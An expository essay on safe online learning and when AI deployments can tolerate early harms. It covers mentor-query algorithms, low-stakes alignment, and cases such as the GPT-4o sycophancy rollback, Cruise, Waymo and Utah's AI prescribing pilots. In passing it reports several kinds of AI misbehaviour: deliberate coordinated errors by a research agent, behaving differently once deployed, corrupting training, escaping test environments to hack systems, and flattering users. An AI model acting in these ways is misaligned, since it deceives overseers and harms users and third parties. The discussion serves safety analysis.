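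Suppose $L = 1$ and the learner asks 100 questions in 10,000 rounds. With 200 sections, the learner asks no questions in at least half of them and can only guess there. It guesses wrong in about 2,500 rounds, and each wrong guess adds 1/800 on average to the risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 5%, while the mentor's is 100%. With 1,000 questions in a million rounds and 2,000 sections, the learner's chance drops below one in a trillion.

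The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were as many sections as rounds, the risks would be so small that even a learner that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least about 61%.

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by limiting this complexity. The learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must satisfy one of two conditions:

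- It has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner finds out the right answer after every round.
- It has a finite VC dimension, and no small set of situations is too likely to come up. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations to which the policies can assign two actions in every possible combination.

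A mentor might give the higher of two doses to every patient above some weight cutoff. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep choosing patients so close to the unknown cutoff that the learner keeps guessing wrong. If the patients' weights are spread out at random, few fall that close to the cutoff.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

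The algorithm that achieves the positive result combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a check for unfamiliar situations. It first replaces the class of policies with a finite list that approximates it and gives every policy on the list the same weight. Each round then has four steps:

1. With a small fixed probability, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
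2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. It looks for an earlier case, close to the current one, in which a check like this one led it to ask and the mentor chose the action that the policy now proposes. If it finds none, it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the case.
4. If it finds one, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the check in step 3 limits the added risk of each. If situations have $n$ dimensions, the number of wrong actions is of order $T^{1/(2n+1)}$ and the added risk of each is of order $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Multiplying the two gives a regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, which approaches zero as $T$ grows. The table shows the values for one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms.

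| | 10,000 rounds | 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 22 | 100 |
| Extra risk from each | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| Total extra risk | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| Questions to the mentor | 2,154 | 100,000 |
| Share of rounds with a question | 22% | 10% |

The learner makes more mistakes in the longer run, but each is so much less dangerous that the total risk falls. It also avoids the early burst of harm seen with the primal-dual learners. Its store of earlier cases is empty at the start, so it always asks the mentor in round 1 and keeps asking whenever it meets something new, which takes up more of the mentor's time early on.

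### When actions change what happens next

In this model, the learner's actions don't affect which situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) removes this restriction. Its agent moves through an infinite set of states, is never reset, and has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Regret compares the total rewards that the mentor and the agent earn when run separately from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches a state with a reward of 1 per round and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret keeps growing until the end.

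The proof has three steps. The first turns any suitable algorithm that receives the right answer in every round into one that asks for it in a random share of rounds. The second adds the check for unfamiliar states, which makes the total extra risk of catastrophe subconstant. The third shows that any algorithm with such a guarantee also earns almost as much reward as the mentor, because its regret is at most $T+1$ times its bound on the extra risk.

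The factor $T+1$ appears because an agent that leaves the mentor's path may make an irreversible mistake and lose the reward of every remaining round. If the total chance of leaving the path is 3%, the expected loss is at most about 3% of the largest possible reward. A merely sublinear bound on the risk would be useless, since multiplying it by $T$ would give a bound on the loss that exceeds the largest possible reward.

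Regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. In one dimension, a run of a million rounds would involve about 32,000 questions and a loss of about 32,000 out of a possible million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions, both figures rise to about 534,000, and the run would have to last $10^{22}$ rounds for the share of rounds with a question to fall to 10%. A patient's record can easily include more than ten relevant features, so the theorem shows that such learning is possible in principle but gives no useful guarantee for a realistic run.

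Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and two other limits. The agent has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and it has to measure the similarity of states without error. In their example, X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to place them far apart. Recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem in machine learning. If the agent mistakes a new state for a familiar one, it doesn't ask the mentor, and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

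### Bayesian agents with a mentor

Two older approaches judge unfamiliar actions by probabilities over possible worlds instead of by similarity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns a probability to every world in a countable list. It considers the most probable worlds that together make up a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. It defers to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

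With a high enough $\beta$, this agent probably never causes any event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not describe the event. For each world on the list, there is a second world that is identical until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until the event happens, both worlds fit the evidence equally well. If the agent considers the second version of the true world, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

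The chance that the agent ever causes the event is at most $(1-\beta)/w$, where $w$ is the initial probability of that second version. If $w$ is 1 in 100,000, lowering this bound to 1% requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. The list must contain the true world and the mentor's policy, and the event must be simple enough for the worlds on the list to compute. In general, no computer can do the calculations in a reasonable time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking tends to zero, but they give no rate for either.

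The guarantee for Kosoy's agent includes rates but needs stronger assumptions. The agent considers finitely many hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions. Its advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some minimum probability in every state. The agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed interval. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise, it leaves the choice to the advisor.

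An advisor who is safe but otherwise mediocre is enough, because the agent learns which of the safe actions is best. Ignoring constants, an agent that plans about 10,000 rounds ahead has regret of order 1,000 and delegates about 10 times. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses make both bounds at least 1,000 times larger, and the regret bound then exceeds the largest possible loss. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in a finite world can eventually ask about every state, whereas an agent in the real world never meets exactly the same state twice.

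### Without anyone to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always gives a reward of zero. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but its reward can be arbitrarily negative. The learner knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there.

If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss from that round alone. Many standard bandit algorithms take this risk because they start by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut's learner acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where its data do not show that acting is harmful. Its regret is sublinear if the situations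 come from a fixed distribution.

Caution fails if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose $L = 1$, the run has 10,000 rounds, and every situation is 10,000 units away from anything the learner knows. Acting might earn 1 each time or lose 9,999. A learner that never acts may miss a total reward of 10,000, but one that acts even once may lose 9,999.

This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor. The trusted region grows with the planned length of the run, so a learner with a longer run may make larger single mistakes. In the algorithm with a mentor, a longer run makes the learner treat fewer situations as familiar. The guarantee also requires abstaining to be harmless, just as stopping must be for a learner that has used up its harm budget.

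### When no single decision matters much

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed first studying what he calls low-stakes situations, in which people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system therefore must not be able to seize resources or corrupt its own training before retraining changes its behaviour.

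Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The largest difference that a single decision can make is $\rho$, assuming that the system behaves as intended from then on. The delay before retraining, counted in decisions, is $k$. The goal is to lose at most on the order of

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that behaves as intended throughout. If a decision can cost at most $100 and retraining takes 50 decisions, this is $500,000 over 10,000 decisions, or half of the largest possible loss. Over a million decisions it is $5 million, or 5%. Constants aside, the bound rules out the worst case only after $k^2$ decisions. It rules out nothing if one decision can destroy everything of value, because $\rho$ alone is then as large as the total at stake.

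The argument for the bound splits the total loss into losses from single decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of everything if the system gives output $y$ at time $t$ and behaves as intended afterwards. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^*$ the intended one. After the system has given $y_t$, the best it can still achieve is the value of giving the intended output next, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*) = U_t(y_t)$. The intermediate values cancel, and the total loss is

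$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big).$$

This is ordinary regret, which gradient descent keeps to order $\sqrt{T}$ under standard assumptions. If the kind of input changes, the system may behave badly until it is retrained on the new inputs. Under the low-stakes condition, this delay does little harm.

Christiano gives several reasons for starting with the low-stakes problem. It separates finding a good training objective from making a system reliable in new situations. It is precise enough for researchers to check whether a proposal works, whereas he did not know how to define the remaining problem of catastrophes as precisely. The low-stakes problem is also no harder than the full one, so a researcher who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the full one too. Finally, a good objective would help with catastrophes later, because searching for rare failures requires a definition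 of failure.

One objection is that the condition assumes away what people fear most, an abrupt and irreversible disaster. Christiano replies that low-stakes decisions can still add up to disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people cannot understand what each step does, their situation can deteriorate through steps that no one would have stopped individually.

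### Weak points of the low-stakes bound

Slow deterioration is possible because the bound holds only if someone correctly judges the value of each decision. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute $U_t$, since some consequences become clear only years later, and he expects to settle for a weaker guarantee based on what people can reasonably predict. Systematic errors are the main danger because their loss can grow in proportion to $T$, as with a biased grader.

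The bound for gradient descent also requires convex losses, for which steps downhill lead towards the overall minimum. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Christiano argues that if training fails to find the best network, the failure should hurt intended and unintended behaviour alike, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. He thinks the experiments he knows of are consistent with this view. So for neural networks, the bound is a plausible conjecture.

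Correlated decisions are harder to deal with. If a door has ten locks, opening one does no harm while the other nine stay closed, so a designer who examines decisions one at a time would conclude that $\rho$ is tiny. But once nine locks are open, opening the tenth unlocks the door. The formula remains correct only if $\rho$ covers the worst decision in any state the system could bring about itself, and that value may be very large.

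Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, address this problem for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Continued training is supposed to keep its error rate low, but the remaining errors might form a coordinated plan. At an error rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions makes about ten errors. If a harm requires ten particular errors, an agent would rarely make them all by chance, but it could make them deliberately. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much damage as possible, and ask how many bad actions would produce an unacceptable outcome. They propose resetting the agent's isolated data centre after each run to limit how many such actions it can combine. If a handful is enough, they conclude, retraining comes too late, and developers need evidence before deployment that the agent will not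 behave differently once it is in use.

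## Which AI deployments can tolerate violations concentrated early?

A sublinear bound makes an early burst of harm negligible on paper once the run is long enough. Whether people can accept the burst in practice depends on six facts about the deployment:

- how large a single harm can be
- whether anyone can repair it or compensate for it
- how long it takes to detect a problem and correct it
- whether the people harmed early also gain from the later safety
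- how well the operator observes harm
- how many copies of the system act before a correction reaches them

### Where the tests come from

The bounds are stated in units of harm, and they assume that one round can add only a limited number of units. A theorem that allows a violation of 100 over 10,000 rounds allows 100 late parcels, which are a nuisance, or 100 deaths, depending on what a unit represents. Even Christiano's low-stakes bound gives no guarantee if one action can destroy everything at stake.

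A designer should use a signed total, in which later restraint offsets earlier violations, only when the harm can be repaired. This works for financial losses, since a refund leaves a client roughly where they started. An insurance payment after an injury helps, but the injury remains, so later restraint shouldn't reduce the recorded violation.

The learners in the theorems usually see each round's excess before they act again. If that feedback is delayed, the learner does more harm early on and loses more reward afterwards. Suppose that in the example with a fast, harmful action and a safe one, every report of harm arrives 1,000 rounds late. The penalty then stays at zero for the first 1,000 rounds, and the opening burst lasts 1,112 rounds instead of 112. Late reports keep arriving after the learner has stopped taking the fast action, and they raise the penalty to about 10. The learner then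 avoids the fast action for more than 9,000 rounds.

The formulas also don't account for who is harmed. Someone who uses a music app every day for a year gets both the poor suggestions in January and the better ones in June, while the dosing program's first hundred patients gain nothing from the safe treatment of the other 9,900.

Any of the guarantees can fail if harm is measured poorly. Random measurement errors make strict limits hard to meet, and under-reporting is worse. If users report only one harm in ten, a true harm rate of 5% looks like 0.5%, and a monitor that tolerates 1% will probably not raise an alarm.

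### An early phase that lasts an afternoon

A system with more copies gets through its rounds faster. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put active ChatGPT users at 500 million in spring 2025. If each sent only one message a week, the service would answer about 71 million messages a day. The table converts the lengths of some early phases from previous examples into time, for that service and for a clinic network that treats 1,000 patients a day.

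| Early phase | Rounds | At 1,000 a day | At 71 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening burst of the simple primal-dual learner | 112 | 2.7 hours | 0.14 seconds |
| Harmful phase of the anytime algorithm in the one-half example | 1.2 million | 3.3 years | 24 minutes |
| Rounds before the anytime bound rules anything out | 4.1 million | 11 years | 83 minutes |
| FlexDOME's initial phase, by the smallest estimate | 20 million | 55 years | 6.7 hours |

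For the clinics, most of these phases would outlast the program. The chat service would get through all of them between breakfast and dinner, and an operator might conclude that early harm is trivial for a large service. But these times assume that the service learns of each harm at once. In practice people have to notice the harm, report it and agree on a remedy, which takes as long for a large service as for a small one. A rough formula for the harm done before a correction is

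$$\text{chance of harm per action} \times \text{actions per day} \times \text{days until correction}.$$

If the chance of harm is 1 in 100,000 and the delay is two days, the clinics would probably harm nobody, but the chat service would harm about 1,430 people.

Staged release reduces the middle factor. If the operator first gives a new version to 1% of users for two days, the same fault harms about 14 people, provided the operator notices it. Staged release usually misses rare faults. A harm that follows one answer in 10 million has only a 13% chance of appearing during that stage, but happens about seven times a day after full release.

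### Advertising and recommendations

Advertising budgets pass nearly all the tests. Overspending costs money, which the platform can measure exactly and refund. The client who pays too much in the first week also benefits from the savings in the fourth. An average limit therefore suits Yu and Neely's example, in which a client has a budget for a whole period. The remaining risk is that the client runs out of cash during the burst, so the platform should keep window violation below the client's reserve.

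A recommendation system can tolerate early violations when the only harm is boredom. A viewer who is shown dull films in the first week wastes a few evenings but gets better suggestions later. Later suggestions cannot make up for recommending material about self-harm to a teenager. When such harm is possible, the time-averaged limit should cover only ordinary mistakes, and a filter should remove dangerous material before the learner chooses what to recommend.

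### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Chat assistants cause both kinds of harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

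This correction was fast by the standards of most industries, but at 71 million answers a day, about 140 million answers went out in the two days between the full rollout and the changed instructions. If one in a million of these led someone to make an irreversible decision, that would be about 140 people. Nobody knows the real number. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

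OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, but the trial missed the problem because it measured whether they liked the new version, and they did. The training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and OpenAI later concluded that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The measure was therefore biased towards sycophancy, and a longer trial with the same ratings would have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before release and relied on the quantitative results.

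Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, so an operator can infer only so much from a clean record. OpenAI had by then released five major updates to the model in about a year. Each one starts a new early phase, and months of good behaviour by the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

OpenAI responded by promising to block releases over behaviour problems even when the trial data look good, and by planning an opt-in test phase. Early harm is easier to justify among volunteers because they accept the risk and are few. They may also be less vulnerable than the users who most need protection, so a lack of harm among them is weak evidence that everyone else is safe.

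### Driverless cars

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, that is about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

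An average over the whole period could hide a high injury rate early on. If the cars had injured people at the human rate for the first 50 million miles and nobody since, the average would be 0.69, almost the same as the published figure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, rules out this history. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the four cities studied, and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers. Early figures like these are more useful here than another hundred million miles added to a lifetime average.

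Outsiders cannot do the same check for other companies. IIHS points out that operators must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage, outsiders cannot calculate the harm rate that the monitoring methods described earlier require.

A low average rate of violations was not enough in the collision of October 2023. A hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise, its car could not avoid hitting her. The car should then have made an emergency stop, but its software classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

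Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fortune, 2023). That is 0.01 to 0.1 crashes per million miles, or between a twentieth and a half of the human rate for serious injuries. A regulator who required only that the average rate of serious injuries not exceed the human rate might have had no reason to act.

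A rare fault causes crashes more often when many cars share it. The recall record *Cruise Llc* lists 950 potentially affected units, all with the same fault in the same subsystem. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, a fault this rare would produce a similar crash every two and a half to 25 weeks. Shared software also makes repair easier, because a single update fixes every car, whereas one human driver's care doesn't carry over to other drivers.

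Detection took less than a day, as more than 100 Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Those who met with regulators played a video instead of describing what had happened, and in three meetings connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The state suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The department's order also cited the failure to disclose the dragging, so one grave injury alone might not have stopped the fleet. The case shows that the time to correction includes the time a company takes to fully disclose what happened to its regulator.

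For self-driving cars, a limit on the average rate is fine for dents and scrapes, because insurers pay for them. Injuries need a limit on the rate over recent miles, so that a long safe record cannot offset a recent rise. After a new kind of severe failure, every car with the same fault should also stop driving until engineers have fixed it, whatever the average is.

### AI prescribing in Utah

In autumn 2026 Utah began to let an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily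 afterwards. In the third, physicians check a sample every week.

Utah starts with the heaviest supervision and relaxes it as evidence accumulates, whereas a primal-dual learner's penalty for harm starts at zero. The system can still make most of its mistakes early, but in the first stage a mistake shows up on a physician's screen as a disagreement with the physician.

The number of patients is small, though. If none of the first 100 has a bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If none of 600 does, it could still be as high as 0.5%. The company, Nolla Health, says clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations. At exactly 96%, about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would start a treatment that the reviewing physician would not have chosen, and would hear about it a day or so later. Agreement also doesn't measure harm directly,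 because a physician can approve a cream that irritates the patient's skin three weeks later.

The pilot can tolerate these uncertainties mainly because the state has limited the harm a mistake can do. The system may choose only among pre-approved topical treatments. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may not order oral drugs, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The company must have insurance or funds to cover malpractice before the first patient enrols. The office says it is less willing to test uses whose possible harm is larger and harder to undo, so it in effect applies the tests of size and repair.

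The office's description of the stages differs from the press account. According to the office, two independent physicians approve every prescription at first. Reviews become weekly once the physicians have agreed with the system in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and the system has missed none of its exclusion rules. The last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions. The time between reviews matters if something goes wrong late, for instance after a software update. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and its error rate jumps to 5%, a weekly check comes after about 50 wrong prescriptions and a monthly one after more than 200. The company must report a severe reaction within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

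Two pilots that only renew existing prescriptions show how the stages work. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests in advance, and the system must agree with the physician more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, with a threshold of 99%. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time. The stricter second threshold therefore makes sense, although patients have already received those prescriptions by the time physicians review them.

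The other pilot, run by Doctronic, covers nearly 200 common drugs. At first it could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so a group of drugs that made up 1% of the refills could have advanced after two or three cases. The Utah Office of AI Policy has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. Regulators had run into the same problem as the trainers of language models, where a good average over all prompts hid bad answers to a few.

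In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot to stop immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every refill. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the board's worry about refills without clinical oversight applies to the later stages, where the department relies on the benchmarks and on its power to cancel the pilot.

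### Agents with network access

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Such an agent fails almost every test for whether a deployment can tolerate early violations. It can copy or delete data that nobody can recover, it can take thousands of steps before a person looks at the log, and the owners of the systems it breaks into gain nothing from its later good behaviour. The operator may not learn of the harm, because it happens on somebody else's computers. The agent therefore needs limits on each action, enforced from outside by isolation and by human approval for steps that it cannot reverse.

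| Deployment | Can anyone repair the harm? | Time to correction | Suitable guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising budget | Yes, with a refund | Within the billing period | Average limit, with window violation below the client's reserve |
| Ordinary recommendations | Mostly | Days | Average limit for each user |
| Chat assistant, tone and style | Mostly | About three days in April 2025 | Staged release and a limit over short windows |
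| Chat assistant, advice in a crisis | Often not | The same | Limit on every answer, with referral to a person |
| Driverless cars | Damage yes, serious injuries no | 22 days from crash to suspension at Cruise | Limit on the recent injury rate, and a halt after a new kind of severe failure |
| AI prescribing of acne creams | Mostly | A day in the second stage | Physician approval first, then continuous monitoring |
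| Agents with network access | Often not | Possibly after thousands of actions | Limit on every action, with isolation |

### Three limits at once

Most of these deployments need more than one limit, and workplace safety offers a precedent. Occupational exposure limits cap the concentration of a chemical in the air workers breathe. For some chemicals, regulators or advisory bodies combine a limit on the average over an eight-hour shift with a short-term limit, usually on the average over 15 minutes, and a ceiling that the concentration may never exceed.

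Suppose a solvent has an eight-hour average limit of 50 parts per million, a 15-minute average limit of 100, and a ceiling of 200. Under the eight-hour limit alone, a worker could breathe 1,600 parts per million for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of the shift. The 15-minute limit forbids that, but would still allow 1,500 for a single minute if the air were clean for the other 14. The ceiling forbids any exposure above 200, however brief. The eight-hour limit protects against damage that builds up slowly, and the other two protect against irritation or dizziness that a brief exposure can cause.

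An operator could do the same for a chat service with 71 million answers a day. A monthly limit of one minor mistake per 1,000 answers allows about 2.1 million mistakes, and a faulty update that put a mistake in every answer could use them all up in the first 43 minutes. An additional limit of two per 1,000 in any hour lowers the maximum for the first hour to about 6,000 mistakes. The ceiling would be a short list of answers that the service must never give, such as instructions for an overdose.

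Workplace exposure limits are more protective than most limits on AI systems in one respect. They apply to what each worker breathes, so an employer can't offset one worker's exposure with clean air for another, whereas most limits on AI systems average over all users. To match the full protection of exposure limits, an operator would have to keep a separate count for each user, at least for harms that build up in one person, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot.

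### What does excess caution cost?

A zero-harm limit on every system would be simpler, but for many systems it would be a mistake. Waymo has estimated that, at just over 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, suspending a fleet this size for six months would lead to about 23 more such crashes. If a rule had permanently withdrawn the cars after their first serious injury, most of the 55 serious-injury crashes that the company says it has avoided so far would have happened.

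Strict limits can also require evidence that only deployment can provide. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer serious injuries than a human driver, its maker needs about 14 million miles without a serious injury. Safety drivers can supervise some of those miles, but then the record partly reflects their driving. For the chat service, suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that the chance of any serious harm on the following day was below 5%. The operator would have to show 59 consecutive days at full traffic without any serious harm, which no company can do before release.

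An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot rule out irreversible harm, so some safety limits are impossible to guarantee. A designer could train the agent in a laboratory where mistakes are harmless, but Plaut and colleagues expect any sufficiently general agent to still encounter new situations after release. For high-stakes uses, they recommend a designated supervisor, such as a doctor or a driver who can take over.

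Supervisors are scarce, however, which is why Utah began its experiments. If physicians had to approve every refill forever, the AI would save them little time. The Utah Office of AI Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, but this figure overstates the harm from delay because the refill pilots directly help only people who already have a prescription. Others benefit only if clinicians spend the time they save on new patients.

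The argument from delayed benefits assumes that the system is already better than what it replaces, but an early version may not be. Suppose a new driverless car causes serious injuries at twice the human rate for its first 10 million miles and then at Waymo's present rate. The early phase adds about two serious crashes, and the safer phase prevents about as many over the next 10 million miles. A regulator who counts injuries would approve. The two people hurt would not have agreed if they had known they would be hurt, but they might have agreed beforehand, knowing only that their city's roads would be riskier for a year and much safer afterwards. Justifying the early risk by that prior agreement fails if a company tests its cars in one city and offers the finished service in another.
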